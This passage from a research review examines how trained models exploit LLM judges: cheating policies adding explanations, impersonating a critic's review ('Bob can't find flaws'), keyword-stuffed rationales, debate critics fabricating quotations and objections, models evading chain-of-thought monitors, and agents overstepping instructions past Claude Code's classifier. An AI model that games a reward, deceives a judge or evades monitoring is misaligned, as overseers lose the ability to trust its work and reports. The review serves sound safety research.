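
Cheating earns more than honest work when $h - f$ is below 0.65, where $h$ is the share of cheating the judge catches and $f$ is the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags. With a judge that catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, cheating earns 0.8 points and honest work earns 1.25. If justifications reduced the share of cheating caught to below 75%, cheating would earn more. So a justification can be worth adding even if it usually fails to convince the judge.

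The researchers used a language model to find which features of the cheating answers were associated with the judge's mistakes. The table compares cheating answers from runs with and without the judge.

| Feature of cheating answers | Correlation with the judge being right | Without the judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, as a share of the code | −0.12 | 33% | 26% |
| Prose, as a share of the answer | −0.02 | 10% | 22% |
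| Explanation after the code | −0.03 | 5% | 29% |
| Test cases printed with labels | −0.03 | 5% | 21% |
| Printed message "All tests passed!" | −0.04 | 0% | 2% |

The correlations are tiny. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation it accounts for, which is 1.4% for comments and less than 0.2% for each of the others. If a fifth of all cheating answers had an explanation after the code and the judge caught half of all cheating answers, a correlation of −0.03 would mean that it caught the explained ones about 4 percentage points less often than the rest.

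Training can amplify a small advantage over thousands of answers, so the growth in explanations is better evidence than the correlations. Explanations after the code became almost six times as common when the judge was present, and the judge was the main difference between the two sets of runs. But this doesn't prove that explanations spread because they fooled the judge, since comments, which had the strongest link with its mistakes, did not become more common.

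Something in the answers misled the judge, whose accuracy fell by 43% in the three runs where Wong and colleagues checked it. On the same runs, accuracy fell by 30% to 34% for three judges from other developers, none of which had been used in the training. The explanatory features explain too little of the variation to be the main cause on their own.

Used in this simple way, the judge gave limited protection. The policy still learned to cheat in most of the ten runs and solved only slightly more problems after training than before. More capable judges did better, although all the judges had performed about equally well on a test set before training. With GLM 5.1 as the judge, the policy solved 19.4% of problems after training, compared with 12.7% with the original judge. Reasoning before the verdict helped the Qwen judge but made GLM 5.1 less accurate, and it seems to have made GLM 5.1 more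 susceptible to comments that justified overwriting the tests.

Wong and colleagues then improved the set-up by using a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging answers and easier training problems, and tested it in two other environments. In medical conversations, where the policy could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the improved set-up reduced this behaviour to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, where the policy could earn reward by inventing facts, the original judge had no effect, but the improved set-up stopped the policy from inventing them. The spread of explanations under one weak judge is therefore not a reason to expect every judge to fail.

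### Rationales written in the judge's vocabulary

A policy's account of its behaviour can also change without any change to its weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems that check contracts for violations. One model does the checking, a judge scores its results, and an optimiser, also a language model, rewrites the checker's instructions to raise the score.

Part of the score came from a judge that compared the checker's written rationale with a human reviewer's and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimiser rewrote the checker's instructions so that every rationale began with a standard preamble full of those keywords. The pass rate for rationales rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the checker's precision in finding violations did not change.

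This is the clearest case of a justification offered in place of better work, because the optimiser changed the wording in response to the judge's scores while a separate measure of the work stayed flat. The evidence is thin, however, because Wahi's field report covers only one model family and internal systems that outsiders cannot examine. The suites with this kind of judge also appear to have had fewer than 20 cases each. No single suite of that size could produce both percentages, so they probably come from different sets of cases.

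Some of the new passes may have been deserved. In another example, the checker and the human reviewer agreed that a clause was invalid but explained it differently, and the judge failed the checker's rationale because it lacked a standard phrase. If the judge had been failing sound rationales over their wording, a preamble with the right words would have corrected some of those errors. But it would also have helped poor rationales pass, so the score became less informative either way.

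Wahi found the same risk in the safeguard against these problems. A second model, called the Teacher, reviews each proposed change to the instructions. If it rejects one, the optimiser can revise it up to three times, with the earlier objections in its context. A proposal that passes on the third revision may be more acceptable to the Teacher without being better. The system therefore reruns the tests after every approved change. In roughly fifty rounds of optimisation, it reversed six changes that the Teacher had approved, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

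### When OpenAI graded reasoning by accident

These results suggest that developers should worry whenever a training judge can read a policy's reasoning. As Howe and Carroll note, Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that a policy penalized for the content of its reasoning can learn to hide what it is doing. OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally exposed reasoning to judges in its own training, but its findings are more reassuring.

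Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's inquiry into a mistake that let some judges see the chains of thought of recent OpenAI models they scored during reinforcement learning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected judge scored 1.5% of the training transcripts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for several Claude models.

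According to Redwood, OpenAI's main evidence was that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the judges' scores, and that a measure of how well monitors could use the models' reasoning to detect misbehaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the mistake and got the same result on that measure, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, it deliberately let judges grade reasoning. This did not noticeably change properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, even though all but one experiment affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

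Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusions. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is mostly about effects too narrow for OpenAI's measures to detect. For example, the policy might have mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected transcripts, or about 15 of every million transcripts (the review prints a figure ten times as high), and the judge might have marked it down only there. The policy might then learn to stop mentioning the wish without losing it, while the rest of its reasoning stayed readable. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed such evidence.

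OpenAI's comparison of the judges' scores is also too coarse to exclude a small bias. Redwood Research points out that judges with slightly different prompts may disagree 3% of the time anyway, which would hide an effect on 1% of scores. Such an effect could still add up in a training run as large as OpenAI's. Redwood guesses that the run involved roughly ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). If 1.5% of them were affected, and the reasoning changed 1% of those scores, it would have influenced the reward on about 1.5 billion tokens. Some of OpenAI's assurances rest on evidence it did not share, so accepting the conclusion requires some trust in the company.

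The inquiry is consistent with the experiment with the programming loophole. In that experiment, the judge read every answer, and its penalty could cancel the reward for passing the tests. At OpenAI, a few judges saw the policies' reasoning, but it hardly affected their scores, so the policies had little to gain by changing it. The inquiry is good evidence that brief, weak exposure to judges doesn't ruin a model's reasoning as a source of information. It provides much less evidence about a critic that reads the policy's reasons and decides whether to accept them.

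Newer models appear better at misleading monitors that read their reasoning. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could evade such monitors, mostly in tests that instructed it to. The November system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reported that the newer model was better at this in some tests.

### Whether a judge should see the reasons

The simplest safeguard is to hide the policy's account of its behaviour from the judge. Anthropic does this in its coding agent, Claude Code, where a classifier acts as the judge and approves or blocks the agent's actions so that users don't have to. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's own messages or the output of its tools. Anthropic did not want the agent to be able to "talk the classifier into making a bad call".

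Anthropic also tested a judge that could see the agent's messages and the tool output. It performed worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, but Anthropic added both inputs at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's explanations. A judge that saw only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that the user had clearly requested. The judge needs the user's messages because they contain legitimate reasons for what the agent does.

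Even the chosen design let through 17% of the 52 dangerous actions in that test set. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" has not approved overwriting the project's history. So even when the agent's justifications are hidden, the judge can still find a poor justification in the user's words.

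Hiding the account also removes useful information. If an agent deletes a job that the user never named, Anthropic's judge can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. In *Gaming the Judge*, most judges recognised fewer genuine successes when the researchers removed the agents' original reasoning. The largest loss was about 13 percentage points, for o4-mini. The reasoning had apparently helped the judges understand what the agents' clicks were for.

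Developers could instead show the judge everything and warn it not to trust the agent's reasoning. In *Gaming the Judge*, a warning reduced the effect of invented progress on GPT-4o's approvals from 27 to 18 points, and on o4-mini's from 7.5 to 3. But the judges that resisted manipulation best also rejected the most real successes. The researchers conclude that such remedies mainly make judges stricter, without making them better at telling real progress from invented.

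In code review, hiding comments that the judge can't verify may work better than telling it to distrust them. *Trusting the Tool* cites an experiment with false safety claims in code comments, in which separating such comments from the code worked better than the warning. It also cites a test on 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models. A test of that size could miss a modest effect, but misleading comments may be less of a problem for the strongest reviewers.

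Another option is to have the judge reach its own conclusion before it reads the policy's reasons. Zhou's mathematics judges became far harder to fool when they had to write down their own answer first. However, this approach could still fail. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) compared judges of AI agents with and without a cue that pointed to a particular verdict. In the most common failure, a judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion in its own words, and then changed its verdict to match the cue. A developer might therefore have to record the first verdict and require specific new evidence before the judge can change it.

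The strongest argument against hiding a model's reasoning altogether is that the reasoning can reveal misconduct that the actions don't. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. A developer can keep most of this benefit by showing only the work to the judge that supplies the training reward, and having a different model read the reasoning and report to people. These reports never affect the reward.

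That separation is imperfect. Redwood Research notes that training on a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit reasoning that is harder to monitor.

Everyday code review needs a different arrangement, because the author often knows something the reviewer doesn't. The reviewer can treat each reason as a claim to check, as Luo and colleagues did by rewarding acceptance only after the full log had arrived. If the policy's output describes a password as a dummy, the reviewer can try the password on the real server. The reviewer cannot test a claim that a design is "appropriate for this context", so that claim should not change the verdict.

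## Debate training, where critic and policy are trained against each other

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018, based on the idea that a judge is harder to mislead if another model is rewarded for exposing flaws in the answer. In a common recent version, one model answers a question, a critic attacks the answer, and a judge decides whether the answer is right. The judge is usually weaker than the other two, and its weights are frozen. The critic gains whatever reward the answerer loses, and training updates both of them.

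In an early success, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about reading-comprehension questions, with each model arguing for an assigned answer. They found that this training made the judge more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*).

### Why conceding does not pay

The answerer earns $r$, the share of the judge's votes that accept the answer, and the critic earns $1-r$. This table uses invented acceptance rates to show the critic's incentive.

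| | Judge accepts if the critic concedes | Judge accepts if the critic objects | Critic's gain from objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 95% | 85% | 0.10 |
| Wrong answer | 60% | 10% | 0.50 |

The critic does better by objecting whether or not the policy's answer is flawed, and it gains most when there is a real flaw that the judge can recognise. Unlike a code reviewer that loses reward for dismissed comments, it normally gets at least as much reward for a dismissed objection as for a concession, so training shouldn't lead it to withhold objections. But it will then tend to object to everything, and its only incentive to be truthful comes from the judge's ability to tell good objections from bad ones.

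The answerer and critic have opposed rewards, so they cannot both increase their rewards by agreeing. This rules out the kind of collapse that occurred when a model scored its own answers. However, Kenton and colleagues point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Models that were already misaligned might collude to fool the judge.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

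Kenton and colleagues tested debate on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The policy was a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as both answerer and critic with the same weights but different prompts. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The policy solved slightly fewer than the judge at first but soon solved more.

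The main version of the game had three steps.

1. The answerer reasons privately, then writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, then writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all three texts and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes accept it, the answerer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The baseline had no critic, and the judge read only the solution. Another run rewarded the policy for matching the answer key. In the other runs, the researchers used the key only to measure progress on problems kept out of training.

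| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stays level |
| Answer key | 77.3% | – |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. The gain of two percentage points is small, and it comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs with somewhat different settings, and a single run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

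Debate's steadiness after its peak probably matters more than its higher peak. A developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy begins to fall, so in practice the baseline would often end up below 72.6%. The judge's verdicts also stayed correlated with the truth for much longer under debate than in the baseline, where the correlation fell steadily. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and partly because only half of each batch trained the solutions.

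Kenton and colleagues tried two other remedies without a critic, and both did worse than the baseline. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the policy learned to exploit the judge sooner. Accuracy peaked lower and then dropped faster when the policy had to write in short numbered steps.

### A frozen judge that checked less

In the baseline, which had no critic, the answerer learned to include comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by the time it was 60% complete.

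In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. By lunch, letter 8 is done. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters? The answerer reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, and assumed that the secretary would type letter 9 first after lunch, which gives $2^7 = 128$ possibilities. But letter 9 might already be done, or it might arrive at any point in the afternoon, and the right answer is 704.

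The solution then included a review of itself, with the claim that "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the study's name for the critic) and a prediction that the judge would follow the argument easily. The real judge repeated the argument with approval and accepted the answer.

During baseline training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge increasingly repeated the answerer's steps and accepted its unjustified claims. The judge's weights never changed, so this is appeasement rather than softening, as in the Game24 experiment. The policy had learned to write solutions that drew less scrutiny.

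Kenton and colleagues don't establish why the judge did less checking. Language models tend to continue in the direction of the text they are given, so a judge shown a solution that already contains a favourable review may echo the review instead of working through the problem. Deleting the invented comments and showing the judge the same solutions again would test this. Whatever the cause, a developer with no answer key could track the length of a judge's evaluations and look more closely if it fell steeply, though clearer solutions might also need less discussion.

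Tricks of this kind carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. When the judge supplied the reward, the policy earned nearly as much on new problems as on training problems. When the reward came from the answer key, the gap between new and training problems was much larger, and it widened further when the researchers used only a fifth of the data. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. So even a few problems on which the policy can fool the judge might have a large effect.

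When a critic was present, the answerer did not develop the same habits, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge went through the solution and the critique step by step.

### How the critic changed

The critic's default prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" and instructed it to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by late training. A prompt asking for the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour. The reward also overrode instructions to the answerer. When the answerer was prompted to give wrong answers, training still raised its accuracy to roughly the usual peak.

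Some of the critic's objections were good. In one problem, the answerer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It derived a limit for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that no three positive numbers reach that limit, and the judge rejected the answer.

The critic also learned to nitpick, for example by complaining that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. Such complaints seldom won a majority of the judge's votes, but a complaint that wins just one vote in eight still earns 0.125, while confirming an answer that the judge then accepts unanimously earns nothing. In another exchange, the critic claimed to find an "outcome-changing error" in a correct solution, but the judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

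Kenton and colleagues do not report the critic's hit rate or false-alarm rate. If the critic had objected to every solution when accuracy was at its peak, about three quarters of those solutions would have had the right answer. The judge could then have learned only from the content of the objections, not from the fact that the critic objected.

DeepMind's researchers largely accept this behaviour. They would keep only the answerer's first response at deployment, so the critic exists to improve the training signal. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and they think the method is working correctly even if the critic lies. But they were unhappy with transcripts in which the critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject solutions for "catastrophic" flaws, which they think was a way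 of exploiting the judge.

The lawyer comparison is a reasonable defence of a critic that developers discard after training, but the same critic would make a poor code reviewer. The comparison also leaves out that one set of weights played both roles, so the model a developer deploys has itself been rewarded for misleading a judge. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate on deception and similar behaviour to future work.

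The critic became much less truthful when the judge was weaker. In a separate experiment, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The critic then mainly bluffed. It routinely fabricated quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the answerer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Most of the critic's valid objections were to simple copying mistakes.

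The weakened judge was most accurate when it saw both a critique and the answerer's rebuttal, less accurate with a critique alone, and least accurate with neither. With both, it was nearly as accurate as the stronger judge with a critique alone. The rebuttals fell short of honest debate, however, as the answerer also used capital letters and accusations. Preliminary tests with the stronger judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

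### Word limits

These results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The answerer's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained by debate will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. The critic also has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the answerer has to prepare for any possible attack.

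The main runs used limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each extra word. All three limits worked, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, so the range of safe limits may be narrow.

A limit on length also restricts honest criticism. A critic can say in a few words that a number can't reach some value, but explaining a subtle error in a long proof might take a page. If the explanation doesn't fit within the limit, the critic does better to raise a simpler objection, even a false one. Debate removes the incentive to stay silent, but the length limit it needs to work could still cause the critic to drop some correct objections.

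### When false objections still improve the answers

A concurrent study by Wells and others (2026) had a less reassuring result. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the study had a similar design, with math problems, a weaker judge, and comparison runs that used either no critic or an answer key. The answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this got worse during training.

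Answers can improve while the judge gets worse, because training depends mainly on how much more reward a right answer gets than a wrong one. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and false objections reduce these rates to 60% and 20%. If 80% of the answers are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 82% to 64%. But a right answer is still 40 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so the answerer has as much incentive as before to get the answer right.

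Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told the critic to mislead their weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors, training did not correct this, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The answerer's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. Training can therefore work with a dishonest critic, as long as its lies harm right and wrong answers about equally. If they harmed right answers more, the answerer would have less incentive to be right.

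DeepMind attributes the different results to the task being too easy for the model that Wells and others trained. At the start, the model could already solve most of the problems and the judge could assess most of the answers. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and others weakened the model by limiting the length of its reasoning. In DeepMind's experiment, the policy still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

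The explanation is plausible because when most answers are right, a critic has few real flaws to report and earns reward mainly by raising false objections. But the two studies used different models and trained them differently, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of problem difficulty. DeepMind's critic also exploited the judge on harder problems until the researchers limited the length of its critiques, so harder problems evidently don't prevent the failure by themselves.

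### Whether the critic has to keep learning

A stable win rate can hide progress on both sides, so Kenton and colleagues paired each checkpoint of the answerer with critics from up to 5% of the training run earlier or later. Later answerers did better against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against a given answerer until about 25%. After those points, both seem to have stopped improving, and there was no clear sign that they were cycling through the same strategies.

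These pairings measure who wins, which depends on persuasion as well as truth. A critic that got better at bluffing and worse at finding errors could have kept the same win rate. The pairings also cover only neighbouring checkpoints, so they can't show whether the final critic still catches the kinds of mistake the answerer made at the start of training.

In other preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced the learning critic with a frozen model and got results similar to or worse than the baseline without a critic. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the answerer, though they give few details of these runs. The conclusion makes sense if the answerer learns what a frozen critic misses, just as it does with a frozen judge.

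Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, got a different result in 2026 using best-of-N selection, a substitute for training that takes less compute. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if the answerer and critic submitted only the ones that did best with the judge. This method imitates the pressure of training without changing any weights, and the researchers can apply it to the answerer and the critic separately.

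The study used 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting the solutions that a weaker judge liked best made the answers less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. But selecting the most effective critiques, instead of using ordinary ones, made almost no difference on any of the three tasks. The estimates are too noisy to rule out a small benefit, and the researchers consider the question open.

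The two results may not conflict. Best-of-N selection treats each question separately and chooses among solutions that the model would have written anyway. During training, a trick that works on one problem can spread to all of them, as the impersonations did in DeepMind's baseline. An ordinary critic may be good enough until the answerer learns what the critic fails to catch, which the answerer could not do in the best-of-N experiment.

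Arcadia's transcripts also show how a judge can come to ignore a correct objection. To save money, the researchers had turned off the critic's private reasoning, so the critic reasoned in text that the judge could read. It often named several supposed flaws and withdrew them before it found a real one, and by then the judge discounted its claims.

### Judges that can use a critic

Part of the problem in debate is that the judge cannot always recognise a true objection. To study this, Kenton and colleagues froze the answerer and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when they rewarded it for its own verdict, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict.

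The policy could therefore recognise many right answers, so its false objections in debate were probably due more to the reward than to a lack of ability. The slow progress also suggests that an honest critic would have a harder task than an adversarial one, because it has to persuade the judge in both directions. The judge may be too inconsistent to give a clear signal or too resistant to changing its verdict, but Kenton and colleagues did not determine which.

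*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when a weaker judge benefits from a critic, without training any models. In each of five pairings, a strong model answered programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker one judged the answers. In the baseline, the answerer could defend its answer but there was no critic. In debate, another instance of the strong model acted as the critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the answer based on its own assessment.

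The table shows how much the judge's score changed when the researchers added a critic. The score averages F1 on right answers and F1 on wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Answerer and critic | Judge | Change in score (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
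| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing depends on the judge's prompt, and was 7.3 points with a simpler one. Where the critic helped, it did so mostly by reducing the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected right answers about as often as before.

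Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge must treat the critique as a set of claims to check. Both conditions failed in the last two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement instead of resolving it. Since the conditions failed together and there were only five pairings, the study can't show how much each one matters.

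GPT-OSS-20B is another judge that checks less without any change to its weights. In DeepMind's baseline, the cause seems to have been a solution with a built-in review, and here it was the presence of a real critic. Developers who add a critic to a weak judge could therefore end up with less scrutiny than before.

The untrained critics in this study mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers and seldom invented objections to right ones. DeepMind's critic also conceded often at first. Critics may more often start out too lenient than too harsh, and debate training can overcorrect this until they invent objections to right answers.

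Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument neither helped nor harmed. This is consistent with DeepMind's preliminary result for its stronger judge. DeepMind's weakened judge did benefit from a rebuttal, but that was during training, when the answerer and critic could adapt to the extra round. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added a mathematics task in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and described the requirement more simply, as a minimum level of capability for the judge.

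### Objections that an outside check must confirm

A critic in debate earns reward when the judge believes it. *RLAC* (2025) describes a method that instead rewards the critic only when an outside check confirms its objection. In one task, a model writes a short biography, and the critic picks out a claim that is probably false. A program compares the claim with Wikipedia, so capital letters and fabricated quotations don't help the critic. The critic earns 1 if the claim is false, the writer earns 1 if it is true, and the other model earns 0.

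The critic also means the program doesn't have to check every fact. With Qwen3-8B and eight-sentence biographies, training with the critic raised the share of true facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks.

The researchers repeated the experiment with the smaller Qwen3-4B and changed one part at a time. The table gives the average number of facts per biography.

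| Training | True facts | False facts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Critic keeps learning | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Check gives random results | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

Training with the frozen critic produced the highest share of true facts, but partly because the writer included fewer facts of any kind. A developer who looked only at the percentage would have preferred the frozen critic. The writer also learned to avoid the errors that critic looked for, and eventually only about 19% of the facts the critic challenged were false. About 18% of all facts in the finished biographies were false, so by then the critic may have been doing little better than picking facts at random.

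When the critic kept learning, about 40% of its objections were still correct after 16 rounds, which is much better than chance. Most were wrong, even though a wrong objection earned it nothing. Its precision was low partly because the writer had improved and the critic has to name a fact every time.

In the second task, programming, the critic proposed a test that the program might fail, and the validator checked whether it did. Over three rounds, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while a learning critic's share stayed above 39%. On one benchmark, the model solved 93.3% of problems with the learning critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of about two problems. Both tasks support DeepMind's view that a critic has to keep learning, but the programming result is weak evidence that continued learning makes a large difference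 to the final programs.

The outside check has to be reliable, because the random results in the table left the writer slightly worse than before training. But it doesn't have to be perfect, since the model still improved in the programming task, where the validator relied on a simulated solution that could contain errors.

This method suits tasks in which a critic can reduce its objection to a specific claim that can be checked with a program or reference work, such as a date in a biography, a program's output for a given input, or a step in a formal proof. *RLAC* suggests that the method could extend to stories and scientific writing, but someone would first need to build a way to check them. No existing test can determine whether a plot drags or a program's design will be hard to maintain.

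This training also gives a critic no incentive to raise correct objections that the check can't confirm. The Wikipedia check covers only facts that appear in the biography, so a critic would get no reward for pointing out that the writer left out the subject's most important achievement.
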